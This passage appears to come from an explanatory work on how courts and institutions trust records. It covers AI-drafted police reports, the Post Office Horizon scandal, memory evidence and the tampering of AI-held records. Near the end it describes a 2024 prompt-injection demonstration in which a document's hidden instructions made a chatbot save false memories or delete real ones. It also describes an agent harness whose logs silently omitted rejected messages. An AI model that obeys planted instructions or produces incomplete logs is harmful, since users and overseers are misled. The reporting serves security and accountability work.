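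They found no significant difference, but their main analysis was imprecise because a few reports took extremely long. It estimated a saving of 30 minutes per report, with a margin of error from a saving of about 107 minutes to a loss of about 48. A further analysis, which left out the longest 5% of reports, was much more precise. It found that officers with Draft One took about three minutes longer than the others, who averaged 47 minutes, with a plausible range from four minutes faster to ten minutes slower. A modest saving is therefore still possible, but 82% is not credible for this department.

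Part of the explanation is that the narrative is only part of a police report. Officers also have to enter details of every person they spoke to and item they collected, and many already used templates for common offences. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48% of the officers who had used the tool said afterwards that it had saved them time. People's impressions of such a tool are evidently a poor substitute for measuring how well it works.

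Checking the drafts also takes time. The police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and EFF reports that their deputy chief blamed the time officers spent reviewing drafts. This is less disappointing for oversight than for a short-staffed police chief, because it suggests that officers were reading the drafts. A department that reports large time savings should have to show that they didn't come from skipping the review. Fradella and White report that officers trying the tool in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves.

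### Frogs and knives

In Heber City, Utah, an AI-written report said that an officer had turned into a frog, because the officer's body camera had picked up a film playing in the background. The case was widely mocked, including in Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog*. But as the Federation of American Scientists article notes, an error this easy to spot does no harm. A different film might have led to a much more believable error.

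Fradella and White describe a believable error that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. A Draft One report included the claim that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that." The officer caught the mistake because they were testing the tool on an old case and comparing the draft with the video. A busy officer on an ordinary shift might have missed it, because a threat seems plausible in a report about a hidden gun.

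In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University produced reports with three kinds of generative AI and found an even subtler error. In an assault case, they told the AI that the victim had not gone to a medical facility, but gave no reason. The report said the victim had *refused* to go. Victims often do refuse, so the sentence would look familiar to any officer, and a defence lawyer could use it to suggest that the injuries were minor. Forbes also used public records to find inaccuracies in the output of Axon's software in Lafayette, Indiana, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026).

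This would matter little if officers reliably corrected the drafts. The Carnegie Mellon team also asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order, and they missed many of the errors. One error they missed was a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when officers encountered him, which could decide whether a court thinks force was justified.

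The exercise took place at a university, and nobody had trained these officers to edit AI text. They also probably remembered less about the events than officers remember about their own cases. The exercise shows that experience in writing reports doesn't automatically make someone good at correcting them, but officers could miss errors at a quite different rate on the job.

Axon's partial answer is to plant errors in drafts and see whether officers remove them. This should catch people who sign without reading. But the planted errors are unlike those that AI tends to make, according to the Federation of American Scientists article, and an officer could learn to remove them while still missing a false "refused". EFF found that Axon had told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

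The models have improved greatly since these tests, and newer ones probably invent fewer details. But even a better model that works only from speech can't record what nobody said.

### Ninety-two experienced reviewers

A supervisor normally reads a report before the department accepts it. In 2026, Adams et al. recruited 92 reviewers to test whether supervisors would catch what the officer missed. All were sergeants or above, and they averaged almost 22 years' experience of approving reports. Together they made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomised trial. An AI had helped to write 20 of the reports, but the reviewers didn't know which ones.

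The reviewers did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of report apart. They gave both kinds similar overall ratings and approved about 22% of each. But they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038), and Adams estimates that the difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

The accuracy result is weaker than it appears, because it was the only significant difference among six ratings. If AI made no difference and the ratings were independent, there would still be about a one in five chance of at least one result this strong. A standard correction for six comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.008. The researchers also point out that all six ratings favoured the conventional reports, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if each rating were a separate coin flip. But the ratings aren't separate, because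 a reviewer who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything, so the six may amount to only two or three independent ratings.

Together, the results give reason to suspect that the AI-assisted reports were somewhat worse, and stronger evidence that they weren't much better. But they measure only how accurate a report *seemed*. If a report falsely says that a victim refused to go to hospital, a reviewer who wasn't at the scene has no way to know, and might even rate the report higher if the false statement is well written.

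People have drawn opposite conclusions about supervisors from this study, and both go slightly beyond the evidence. The ACLU takes the lower accuracy ratings as a sign that experienced police managers aren't fooled by AI's polished prose. The researchers see a failure of oversight, because supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved them just as often. However, supervisors rejected almost four in five reports of each kind, so they were not approving reports routinely. And with only 20 AI-assisted reports, the study could have missed a difference in approval of about ten percentage points. The safer conclusion is that supervisors can send back a report that reads badly but can't supply what the officer who was there remembers.

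Supervisors who know about the tool may also judge the records more favorably. In the survey that followed the Manchester trial, supervisors said they saw noticeable improvements in quality and completeness, but the reviewers in the blind study did not see these improvements.

### Other people's words

Police in Hertfordshire, England, have tried a similar approach with witnesses. Officers interview some victims of domestic abuse by video, and a tool called ADA turns the audio into a witness statement within two or three minutes. The officer checks the statement, and the victim approves and signs it. The statement is supposed to represent the witness's own voice. But *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that the first version of ADA wrote in a mostly academic style and used words that witnesses wouldn't normally use.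 Its statements also contained small omissions and errors, including some details the AI had invented. Extra quality checks offset some of the gains in productivity.

The victim's signature is weak evidence that the record is accurate, because people in the choice-blindness experiments often accepted altered versions of their own statements. A victim who has just described an assault may also be reluctant to argue with a police officer about wording.

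The evaluation also found that ADA helped officers who struggled to write statements, though experienced officers did better without it. The evaluators expected the second version to be better. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) discusses how additions or omissions could strengthen a weak case or weaken a strong one, but it also notes that people leave things out without AI. Using a tool with known faults might make the police more alert to omissions. That is plausible while the tool is new, but Quinn expects users to become complacent as they get used to it.

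Doctors face the same problem when an AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note for them to sign. Most of the figures concern time. The ACLU quotes Adams's summary of a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues, in which doctors who had chosen to use such tools saved about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments and did no less work after hours. This small saving doesn't show how many errors remain in the notes they sign. One possible advantage medicine has over policing is that a patient who reads the note was also at the visit, and might notice that it lists a drug they stopped taking last year. A suspect can also dispute a police report, but has an obvious motive to lie.

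*Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) reports how often people edited an AI's drafts, though in a setting with much lower stakes than police work. People looking for problems in generative AI systems could have another AI draft their reports, and they submitted 150 of 160 such drafts without edits. The drafts may simply have been good, but one participant admitted that when working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it." No comparable figure exists for most police reports because of how Draft One handled its drafts.

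### The draft that disappears

EFF investigated Draft One in 2025 and found that the software didn't keep the first draft or any later version. Once the officer had pasted the text into another records system and closed the window, the draft was gone. The finished report didn't show which words came from the officer and which from the AI.

This was deliberate. In a recorded discussion, an Axon product manager said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that an officer using a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either. EFF replies that a Draft One report, unlike one person's word-processor draft, has two sources, and a reader needs to know which is responsible for a statement.

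EFF is right about this, as one of its examples shows. Suppose a report contains the sentence "the subject made a threatening gesture". That is eyewitness evidence if the officer added it, but if the AI inferred it from an angry exchange on the audio, it is a guess about something the AI couldn't observe. People can check what was said against the body-camera recording, but the recording may not show the gesture, and running the software again might produce different text.

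Quinn's nightmare is an officer on the witness stand who says, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it." Without the AI's draft, nobody can easily disprove this, even if the officer made the sentence up, and an honest officer can't show that a mistake began with the software. According to the Federation of American Scientists article, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. Defence lawyers could raise an error like that for years afterwards, whenever the officer who signed the report testifies. The county's prosecutors refused to accept any narratives written with AI.

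Axon's audit logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed. The police in Lafayette told EFF that they had no way to list their AI-assisted reports, while the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for a disclosure that it required in every one. According to Kiowa County Press, officers elsewhere pasted AI text into reports that they indicated they had written themselves, so their chiefs didn't know which reports contained AI text.

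According to Adams and colleagues, the legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson worries that prosecutors and judges may base decisions on such reports without understanding the limits of AI text, and that defence lawyers can't cross-examine the software. It is also unclear whether the defence should receive the prompts and logs along with the report. Ferguson thinks the danger is greatest in plea bargaining and sentencing for minor offences, where reports could have disproportionate influence.

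He calls the result "generative suspicion". Police need adequate grounds to stop or arrest someone, and Draft One's standard structure includes a passage stating them. A review of Ferguson's article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, highlights how tedious paperwork can check the decision to arrest. An officer who struggles to explain an arrest in writing may realise it was a bad one. If software supplies a fluent explanation, the officer can skip that step, and a reader can't tell whether the stated reason was the one the officer acted on.

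### What the new laws preserve

Two states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025, according to EFF. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any report that contains AI-generated text, and officers must certify that they checked the report for accuracy. California's SB 524 also requires disclosure, but goes further by making departments keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report.

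Under Utah's approach, a defence lawyer learns that there may be a problem but not where to look. The approach also relies heavily on the officer's certificate, and Draft One already prompted officers for a similar one. California's rule would let a court see whether the officer filled in the brackets or deleted them, and researchers could finally count how many errors officers catch. While the bill was pending, EFF said that Draft One's design at the time couldn't comply with it. In a response to the investigation quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon promised to keep developing the tool with police, lawyers and community groups, "including changes as laws evolve."

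Elsewhere, the tools are spreading faster than rules for their use. Jones (2026) reports in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that a small but growing number of departments in Michigan have adopted them, and that the prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, has urged caution.

Even under California's law, a department could keep every version of a report and still have no record of what the officer remembered before reading the software's draft. The first draft the law protects is the software's account of the incident, and the edits show only what the officer thought to change after reading it.

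## What happens when an institution believes the computer over the person?

In the late 1990s, Britain's Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run many of those branches, could not edit Horizon's figures the way a police officer can edit an AI-drafted report before signing it. When Horizon showed that money was missing and a sub-postmaster said it wasn't, the Post Office treated Horizon's figure as proof of a debt, and often of a crime. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

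### Money that was missing only on the screen

Branch staff entered every sale, payment and cash delivery into Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu ran for the Post Office. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower, the difference was called a *shortfall*.

A shortfall was the difference between Horizon's calculation and a person's count, so one could appear without anyone seeing money leave. It looked the same whether someone had stolen cash, someone had mistyped a payment or the software had a fault. In 2015, for example, a fault now named after the Scottish town of Dalmellington recorded an £8,000 cash delivery four times. Horizon therefore showed £32,000 coming in, and £24,000 that had never existed seemed to be missing. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*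 (Fraser, 2019), by the judge in the sub-postmasters' later court case, lists this fault and many others, with the years in which each occurred.

Sub-postmasters who disagreed with a shortfall had no button for disputing it. They could phone a helpline, but to begin the next accounting period they had to pay the difference or let the Post Office record it as a debt. Their contracts made them liable for losses they caused through carelessness or error, and the Post Office generally acted as if that covered every shortfall. Some sub-postmasters entered false cash figures so that the books would balance and the branch could open the next morning. This was false accounting, which is an offence even if no money is missing.

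Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double as she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office, which brought most of these prosecutions itself, eventually charged her with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had reported that he could find no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting instead, hoping to stay out of prison.

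### Why sub-postmasters couldn't prove Horizon wrong

It was reasonable for the Post Office to doubt any one sub-postmaster, because thieves usually deny stealing and a single denial is weak evidence. But if hundreds of people in different towns, most of them strangers to each other, report the same kind of impossible loss, their denials together are strong evidence of a common cause. Only the Post Office could see all of those reports, and it told many sub-postmasters, including Hamilton, that nobody else was having trouble. This kept them from finding each other and comparing notes.

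The Post Office could also have looked at the number of convictions. Mayer Brown gives a total of only 90 for the 11 years before 1999, or about eight a year, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The rate then rose to more than 50 a year. That was a good reason to check Horizon, though it didn't prove the system was faulty, because better accounting might catch thieves whom paper ledgers had missed. One way to check was to ask where the money had gone. The Court of Appeal reviewed the convictions in 2021 and found that the prosecution had typically depended on Horizon's data and had no independent evidence of any real loss.

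A sub-postmaster who suspected a fault had little chance of finding it. The branch terminal could print some reports, but Fujitsu held the detailed transaction logs and its engineers' records of known faults. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, phoned for help 91 times about his shortfalls. In 2007 the Post Office won a civil case against him over a loss of about £26,000. Castleton, who represented himself, could say that he hadn't taken the money but couldn't show what Horizon had done. The judge decided that the system had been working properly and that the shortfall was "real, not illusory". Having to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

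Even a full set of logs could have incriminated the wrong person. Fujitsu's support staff could remotely insert or change transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing, and some of those entries looked as if someone at the branch had made them. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible. An entry under a sub-postmaster's name is poor evidence that the sub-postmaster made it, unless the log reliably shows who made each entry and nobody can alter it undetected.

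Some people at the Post Office knew more than they told the courts. In the autumn of 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a fault that made the books at dozens of branches appear to balance when they didn't. According to a note of the discussion, branches might lose confidence in Horizon if the fault became widely known, and it could affect legal cases in which sub-postmasters were disputing Horizon's data. That October, Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, went on trial for stealing £74,000. Her lawyers had not seen the note. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

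### What the High Court and the inquiry found

Sub-postmasters eventually pooled their evidence when 555 of them sued the Post Office together. In its December judgment, the High Court (2019) found that the original version of Horizon had been far from robust and that its replacement, Horizon Online, was better but still had a significant number of faults. Mr Justice Fraser called the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". He also found that faults in both versions could cause false shortfalls, that Horizon generally did not alert sub-postmasters to the faults, and that Fujitsu had been able to change branch accounts remotely.

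A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, then heard 298 witnesses over 226 days, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*. The inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams concluded that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* reports his finding that the Post Office nonetheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

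This finding affects how far Horizon counts as a case of deference. A manager who sincerely trusts a computer is deferring to it, but one who knows about its faults and still presents its figures as reliable is using other people's deference. Both seem to have happened at the Post Office. The judges and juries, who mostly didn't know about the faults, had much more reason to trust the figures than the senior staff did.

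The convictions were only part of the harm. *'Wholly unacceptable' behaviour from Post Office and Fujitsu allowed Horizon IT Scandal* (Boad, 2025) reports that around 10,000 people suffered from false claims of shortfalls. Many of them never appeared in a criminal court, but paid the Post Office money they didn't owe or lost their businesses. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, admits that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

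The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Hamilton's and Misra's, but clearing people one at a time was slow. On 24 May 2024, Parliament quashed most of the rest by law, a very unusual step. Even then, the news could take a long time to arrive. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told Parliament about a postmistress from Northumberland whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998. She did not receive the letter overturning her conviction until February 2026, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

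### The presumption that a computer was working

The Post Office also benefited from a change in the law. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly, that nobody had misused it, and that any faults had not affected its output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The Post Office had supported the change, according to Computer Weekly, a trade publication that investigated Horizon for years.

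The courts then fell back on an older common-law rule, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Law Commission had thought this safe because most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. That reasoning may hold for a frozen screen or a mistyped price, but it doesn't cover a software fault that counts a clerk's cash delivery four times without any visible sign.

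In theory, defendants need only some evidence that the computer might have been faulty to overcome the presumption, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence that sub-postmasters needed, and the defence had to know what to ask for. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, argues in the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* of 11 February 2026 that the presumption has, in effect, reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases. Hamilton told Computer Weekly that it shouldn't be "up to the accused to prove that the computer wasn't working".

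Courts have had trouble with their own software too. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to revelations that the courts service for England and Wales had covered up a fault that made evidence go missing or appear to be missing.

Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, which would have put the burden on the party better able to investigate but might not have saved many sub-postmasters. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from the early 1990s, Britain's highest court decided that section 69 didn't require a computer expert and accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working. A Fujitsu engineer could have said much the same about Horizon, and one did give evidence for the prosecution at Misra's trial. A new rule wouldn't help much unless it also made prosecutors disclose known faults.

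### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. Mayer Brown reports that the ministry's proposals involve keeping the presumption, and the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence* (2025) explains that any change would cover only evidence generated by software, including AI software. The ministry wanted to exclude material that a device merely captures or records. The new rules would then presumably cover a Horizon balance and an AI-drafted police report, but not the body-camera audio behind the report.

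That is a sensible place to start, because a program that calculates or writes something can introduce errors that a recording doesn't have. But the line between recording and generating will be hard to draw, since a phone that removes a bystander from a photograph as it takes the picture is doing both.

By early 2026, the government had not announced a new rule. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment in February after the minister, Baroness Levitt, hinted at a compromise. In the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* of 10 March, peers expected the government to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on technology regulation, called this a "quick fix". She asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

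The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) describe a cautious fix. The committee, which writes the procedural rules for criminal courts, approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had raised the issue. The draft rules were meant to encourage prosecutors to follow sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which were already law. Under section 129, if a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the party using the statement must prove that the information was accurate. This could help a defendant when a clerk typed in the wrong amount, but it would do much less for a sub-postmaster who entered the right figures into faulty software. The section also leaves in place the presumption that devices work properly.

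The committee's main worry was that demanding proof in every case that a computer was working could have "potentially severe consequences". This objection is serious because phone records, breath tests and shop receipts all come from computers, and most defendants don't dispute them. If prosecutors had to call a software engineer each time, many ordinary trials would become slower and more expensive without becoming fairer. But a rule could require proof only when the defendant disputes the output and the case depends on it, which would cover the typical Horizon prosecution and exclude most receipts.

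The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly came into force on 5 October 2026, more than six years after Fraser's judgment. They did not change the part on hearsay, where the computer rules would go, so they did not weaken the presumption.

The argument over Horizon is recurring with Capture, an earlier accounting program that some branches ran from floppy disks. The government has agreed to compensate people whom Capture harmed, but *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Post Office was still objecting to an appeal against a Capture conviction. The woman convicted in the first case has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

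### The case for trusting documents

In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse*, a 2013 case between an investor and a bank, Mr Justice Leggatt gave a powerful argument for courts to trust people's memories less, although one might conclude the opposite from Horizon.

In *Evidence based on recollection*, Leggatt (2013) argues that the legal system has not absorbed a century of research on memory. He says people assume that vivid memories are accurate and confident witnesses are right, although memories change with each recall and incorporate later information. Witnesses in a lawsuit also tend to have a stake in the result, or loyalty to someone who does.

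Baker (2021) quotes the judge's warning in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* that preparing for a trial also causes "considerable interference with memory". Lawyers take a witness's statement long after the event and revise it several times. The witness rereads the statement and the documents before testifying, and by then may mostly be remembering the paperwork rather than the event.

Leggatt concluded that a judge in a commercial case should place "little if any reliance at all" on what witnesses recall of meetings and conversations, and should work mainly from the documents and from known or probable facts. He still thought cross-examination was useful, partly because it lets lawyers test what the documents mean and explore the witnesses' motives.

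Most of this fits the research on misinformation and source monitoring. The main exception is a witness's confidence on a first, uncontaminated memory test. Witnesses at commercial trials are usually years past that point, so Leggatt's advice applies better to their testimony than to what someone remembers in the week after a meeting.

### Judges who pushed back

Other judges began to quote Gestmin as if it were a rule, which led the Court of Appeal to limit it in *Kogan v Martin* (2019). Julia Kogan, an opera singer, said that she had helped her former partner, Nicholas Martin, write the screenplay for the film *Florence Foster Jenkins*. The trial judge relied on Gestmin and decided that Martin was the only author. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, saying that Gestmin had not laid down a general principle and that knowing about the weaknesses of memory doesn't excuse a judge from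 considering all the evidence. The evidence was also very different from a bank's correspondence with its client, since the two had been living together and many of their conversations were never written down. At the second trial, the judge decided that Kogan was a joint author and gave her a 20% share.

A judge in a medical negligence case made similar criticisms that year. As Quarterly Medical Law Review's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust [2019] EWHC 2053 (QB)* (2019) explains, Judge Gore objected that Gestmin was not a legal principle, that no expert evidence about memory had informed it, and that it was a commercial case. Research largely supports what Leggatt said about memory, which weakens the second objection. The third is more important because both sides in a commercial dispute usually have plenty of emails, whereas hospital staff write the notes and the patient may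 have only a memory. A strong preference for documents therefore favours whoever keeps the records. Sub-postmasters were in much the same position as the patient.

Documents can also be wrong from the start. In a later case, two honest witnesses disagreed about what someone had said at a meeting eight years earlier. One of them had written a note within a day, according to Hill Dickinson's *Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence*. As the law firm Reed Smith explains, a document can preserve a mistake just as a memory can, and the judge tested the note against other evidence instead of automatically accepting it. Writing something down quickly protects against later forgetting, but it does not correct a misunderstanding at the meeting itself.

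33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents* quotes an appeal judge, Lady Justice Arden, who said courts may draw conclusions when a party fails to produce a document that ought to exist. If judges had applied this principle to the Post Office, its failure to produce Fujitsu's fault records might have counted against it. But a judge can draw such a conclusion only if someone realises the records should exist.

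### A person's note and a system's output

The reasons for trusting documents apply much less to Horizon's output. The Post Office could still have used a crude version of Gestmin in its defence, by saying that it had the documents and the sub-postmasters had only their memories.

Leggatt was mostly thinking of emails, letters and notes. Someone who was at a meeting writes down what they heard, usually before anybody is arguing about it. A lawyer can later ask the writer what they meant, how well they could hear, and why they left something out. A Horizon shortfall had no writer to question, because nobody had watched any money disappear. A program calculated the shortfall from many separate entries, so its accuracy depended on both the entries and the program.

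Human and computer errors also differ. Two people who write separate notes of a meeting are unlikely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is useful evidence. But two Horizon printouts could agree because the same fault had affected both. Such a fault could also harm people at many branches who had nothing else in common.

Documents in Leggatt's sense helped the sub-postmasters win in 2019. Fujitsu's engineers had recorded faults as they investigated them, long before the trial, and their notes became some of the best evidence against Horizon. A court that preferred documents and had seen all of them would probably have doubted Horizon much sooner. So the lesson of the scandal is compatible with Gestmin, as long as courts don't treat a system's output as though a witness had written it.

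AI summaries make this harder because they read like a person's notes. If the furniture buyer had emailed a colleague straight after the call to say that delivery on the 14th depended on the deposit, that email would have been the kind of document Leggatt had in mind. The AI summary arrived just as quickly and looks similar, but nobody on the call chose its words, so the buyer's manager could tell a judge very little about why it doesn't mention a deposit.

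### The ball that nobody called out

An institution can believe a machine over a person even when the machine has recorded nothing. In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system that tracks the ball and announces when it lands out. On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Sonay Kartal on Centre Court. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a backhand clearly over the baseline and the system made no call (SuperSport, 2025).

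The umpire, Nico Helwerth, shouted "stop, stop" and told the crowd he was checking whether the system had been running. After a phone call, he announced that the system had been unable to track the point, so the players would replay it. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the match. AP's *Wimbledon call wrong due to electronic system malfunction* reports that the system had accidentally been off for three points and that the tournament had scrapped the video reviews players could once request.

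On court, Helwerth talked about the system, not about where the ball had landed. The evidence that he saw it land out is second-hand. It comes from Pavlyuchenkova, who said he told her so after the match, according to the BBC's *'They stole the game'*. She was understandably annoyed, but she had already won, so she had little to gain by making it up.

If she is right, Helwerth had a memory that was only seconds old, and no record contradicted it. Replaying the point was fair if he was unsure, but it threw away good evidence if he was sure. He may have felt he had no choice. The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, said he had "followed the established process", according to EssentiallySports. *Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova says she 'gets Jelena Ostapenko's point'* (2025) notes that it was unclear from that year's Grand Slam rulebook whether umpires could overrule the technology. Pavlyuchenkova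 thought he was probably scared to make such a big decision. That is only her guess, but a wrong call would have been his own mistake, while a replay let him follow the process without saying what he had seen.

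## Who can tamper with an AI-held record, and what would reveal it?

When Wimbledon's ball-tracking system failed by accident, the crowd learned within minutes that it had not tracked the point. Nobody announces a deliberate falsification, and the experiments with altered files suggest that readers often won't notice one. A record could be altered by the person recorded, its custodian, an outsider, or the AI system that writes or retrieves it. Detection depends largely on which of them had the chance to interfere and at what stage.

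### The person in front of the camera

People who know a device is recording them can switch it off, move out of view or put on a performance. This changes what the device captures, so the file can still be genuine.

In January 2017, a Baltimore police officer's body camera showed him leaving a bag of drugs among some rubbish, walking away, switching the camera on and going back to pretend to find the bag. He didn't realise that the camera automatically saved the 30 seconds before he pressed the button. He said he had been re-enacting a real discovery, but a court convicted him in 2018 of fabricating evidence and misconduct in office. Without those 30 seconds, the video would have shown only a search that turned up drugs, and checking it for edits would have revealed nothing.

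Meetings offer the same opportunity. A supplier who knows that an AI notetaker is running can make a promise over lunch and say something much vaguer on the call. The summary of the call would be accurate, and only someone who was at the lunch could point out that the promise was missing.

### The custodian

The people who keep a record usually have more control over it than the people it describes. They may be able to change the stored file, as Fujitsu's staff could with Horizon accounts, or control the documents that people make from it.

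Police forces hold their own case files. In June 2026, Derbyshire Constabulary in England said it had opened a criminal investigation into one of its officers for suspected perverting the course of justice. The officer had allegedly used AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the case is believed to be the first of its kind in the UK.

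The force gave no details, but in Irish Legal News' *England*, unnamed sources allege that the officer, a detective, had a chatbot prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. They say he asked it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to produce material that would support a decision to charge. Prosecutors are reviewing a number of rape convictions. Cedar News' *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England* (2026) reports that the allegations were still under investigation as of 22 October 2026, and cites a Financial Times report that the force had suspended the officer. None of these reports mentions an arrest or a charge.

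If the allegations are true, the detective used AI to tamper with the record at the derivation stage. A victim who read the finished statement might notice words they had never used. A prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone could check the summary only against the underlying interviews, which the summary is supposed to save them from reading. The detective's prompts could be the best evidence of what he was trying to do, if anyone kept them.

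TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports a separate inquiry, in which the Independent Office for Police Conduct is examining claims that a senior Derbyshire detective used Microsoft's Copilot to form policy decisions, assess risks and justify decisions in criminal investigations. The office, which investigates serious complaints against the police, has made no finding. A short news summary, *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, reports that the two cases involve different officers.

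If these claims are true, the detective's records have the same weakness as an AI-drafted explanation for an arrest, because a reader can't tell whether the detective acted on the stated reasons. Even a complete history of changes to the file wouldn't show that.

### Outsiders who can read, and outsiders who can write

News reports about "hacked" records often don't distinguish between reading a record and changing it. According to GeekWire, the security specialist Alexander Hagenah showed that malicious software on a PC could copy Windows Recall's screenshots without an administrator's password. That is a serious threat to privacy, but copying a screenshot doesn't change the original, so the demonstration doesn't show that an outsider could falsify Recall's history.

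An outsider may also be able to change a record without reading it. A security researcher demonstrated this in 2024, in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, soon after OpenAI gave its chatbot a memory that carries over between conversations. When the chatbot read a document or image from someone else, instructions inside it could make the chatbot save false "memories" about the user or delete all the real ones. Later conversations then drew on the false entries.

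The only sign was a small "Memory updated" notice, which the user could click to see the new entry. To catch a false entry, the user had to read the notice and be sure they had never said that. The researcher recommended that chatbots ask before deleting everything and limit how many memories they save at once. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability, which he thought was a mistake.

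He attacked his own account, and chatbots have changed a great deal since then, so the demonstration shows that planting memories was possible but is little evidence of how often it happens now. Encryption isn't a complete defence against this kind of attack. It stops people from reading a stored memory, but here the chatbot itself made the change, using its normal access.

Someone who can both read and write to the record is a greater risk than someone who can do only one. After reading a year of the furniture company's summaries, they would know which suppliers it uses, what it usually pays and how the notetaker phrases things, and could add a line that looks ordinary.

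### The software that writes the record

An AI system can introduce false information into a record without anyone intending it. Police Professional describes how Copilot invented references to crowd trouble, which West Midlands Police used to justify a ban on fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The affair contributed to the chief constable's decision to retire in January 2026. Outsiders could check the claim because crowd trouble at a football match normally leaves other traces, such as news reports and arrests, but they may have no way to check an invented detail about a private phone call.

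Omissions at the capture stage are harder to find. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports some in widely used software. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as editing files or sending emails, through a program called a *harness*. The harness carries out the model's requests and usually writes the log of what happened. SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks, accepts one request at a time. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent refuses them all, asks for a single request, and leaves both the model's message and its own refusal out of the log.

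SWE-agent had rejected at least one message in this way, or for one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. Every log looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because their test system had kept its own copy of the messages. Most harnesses did better. The researchers judged 33 of 365 unaltered logs misleading, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

### How a chain of hashes exposes a change

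A *tamper-evident* record lets people detect later changes, though it may not prevent them. It usually relies on a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash.

In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

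h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, entry i is the new entry, and h(i−1) is the hash of the entry before it.

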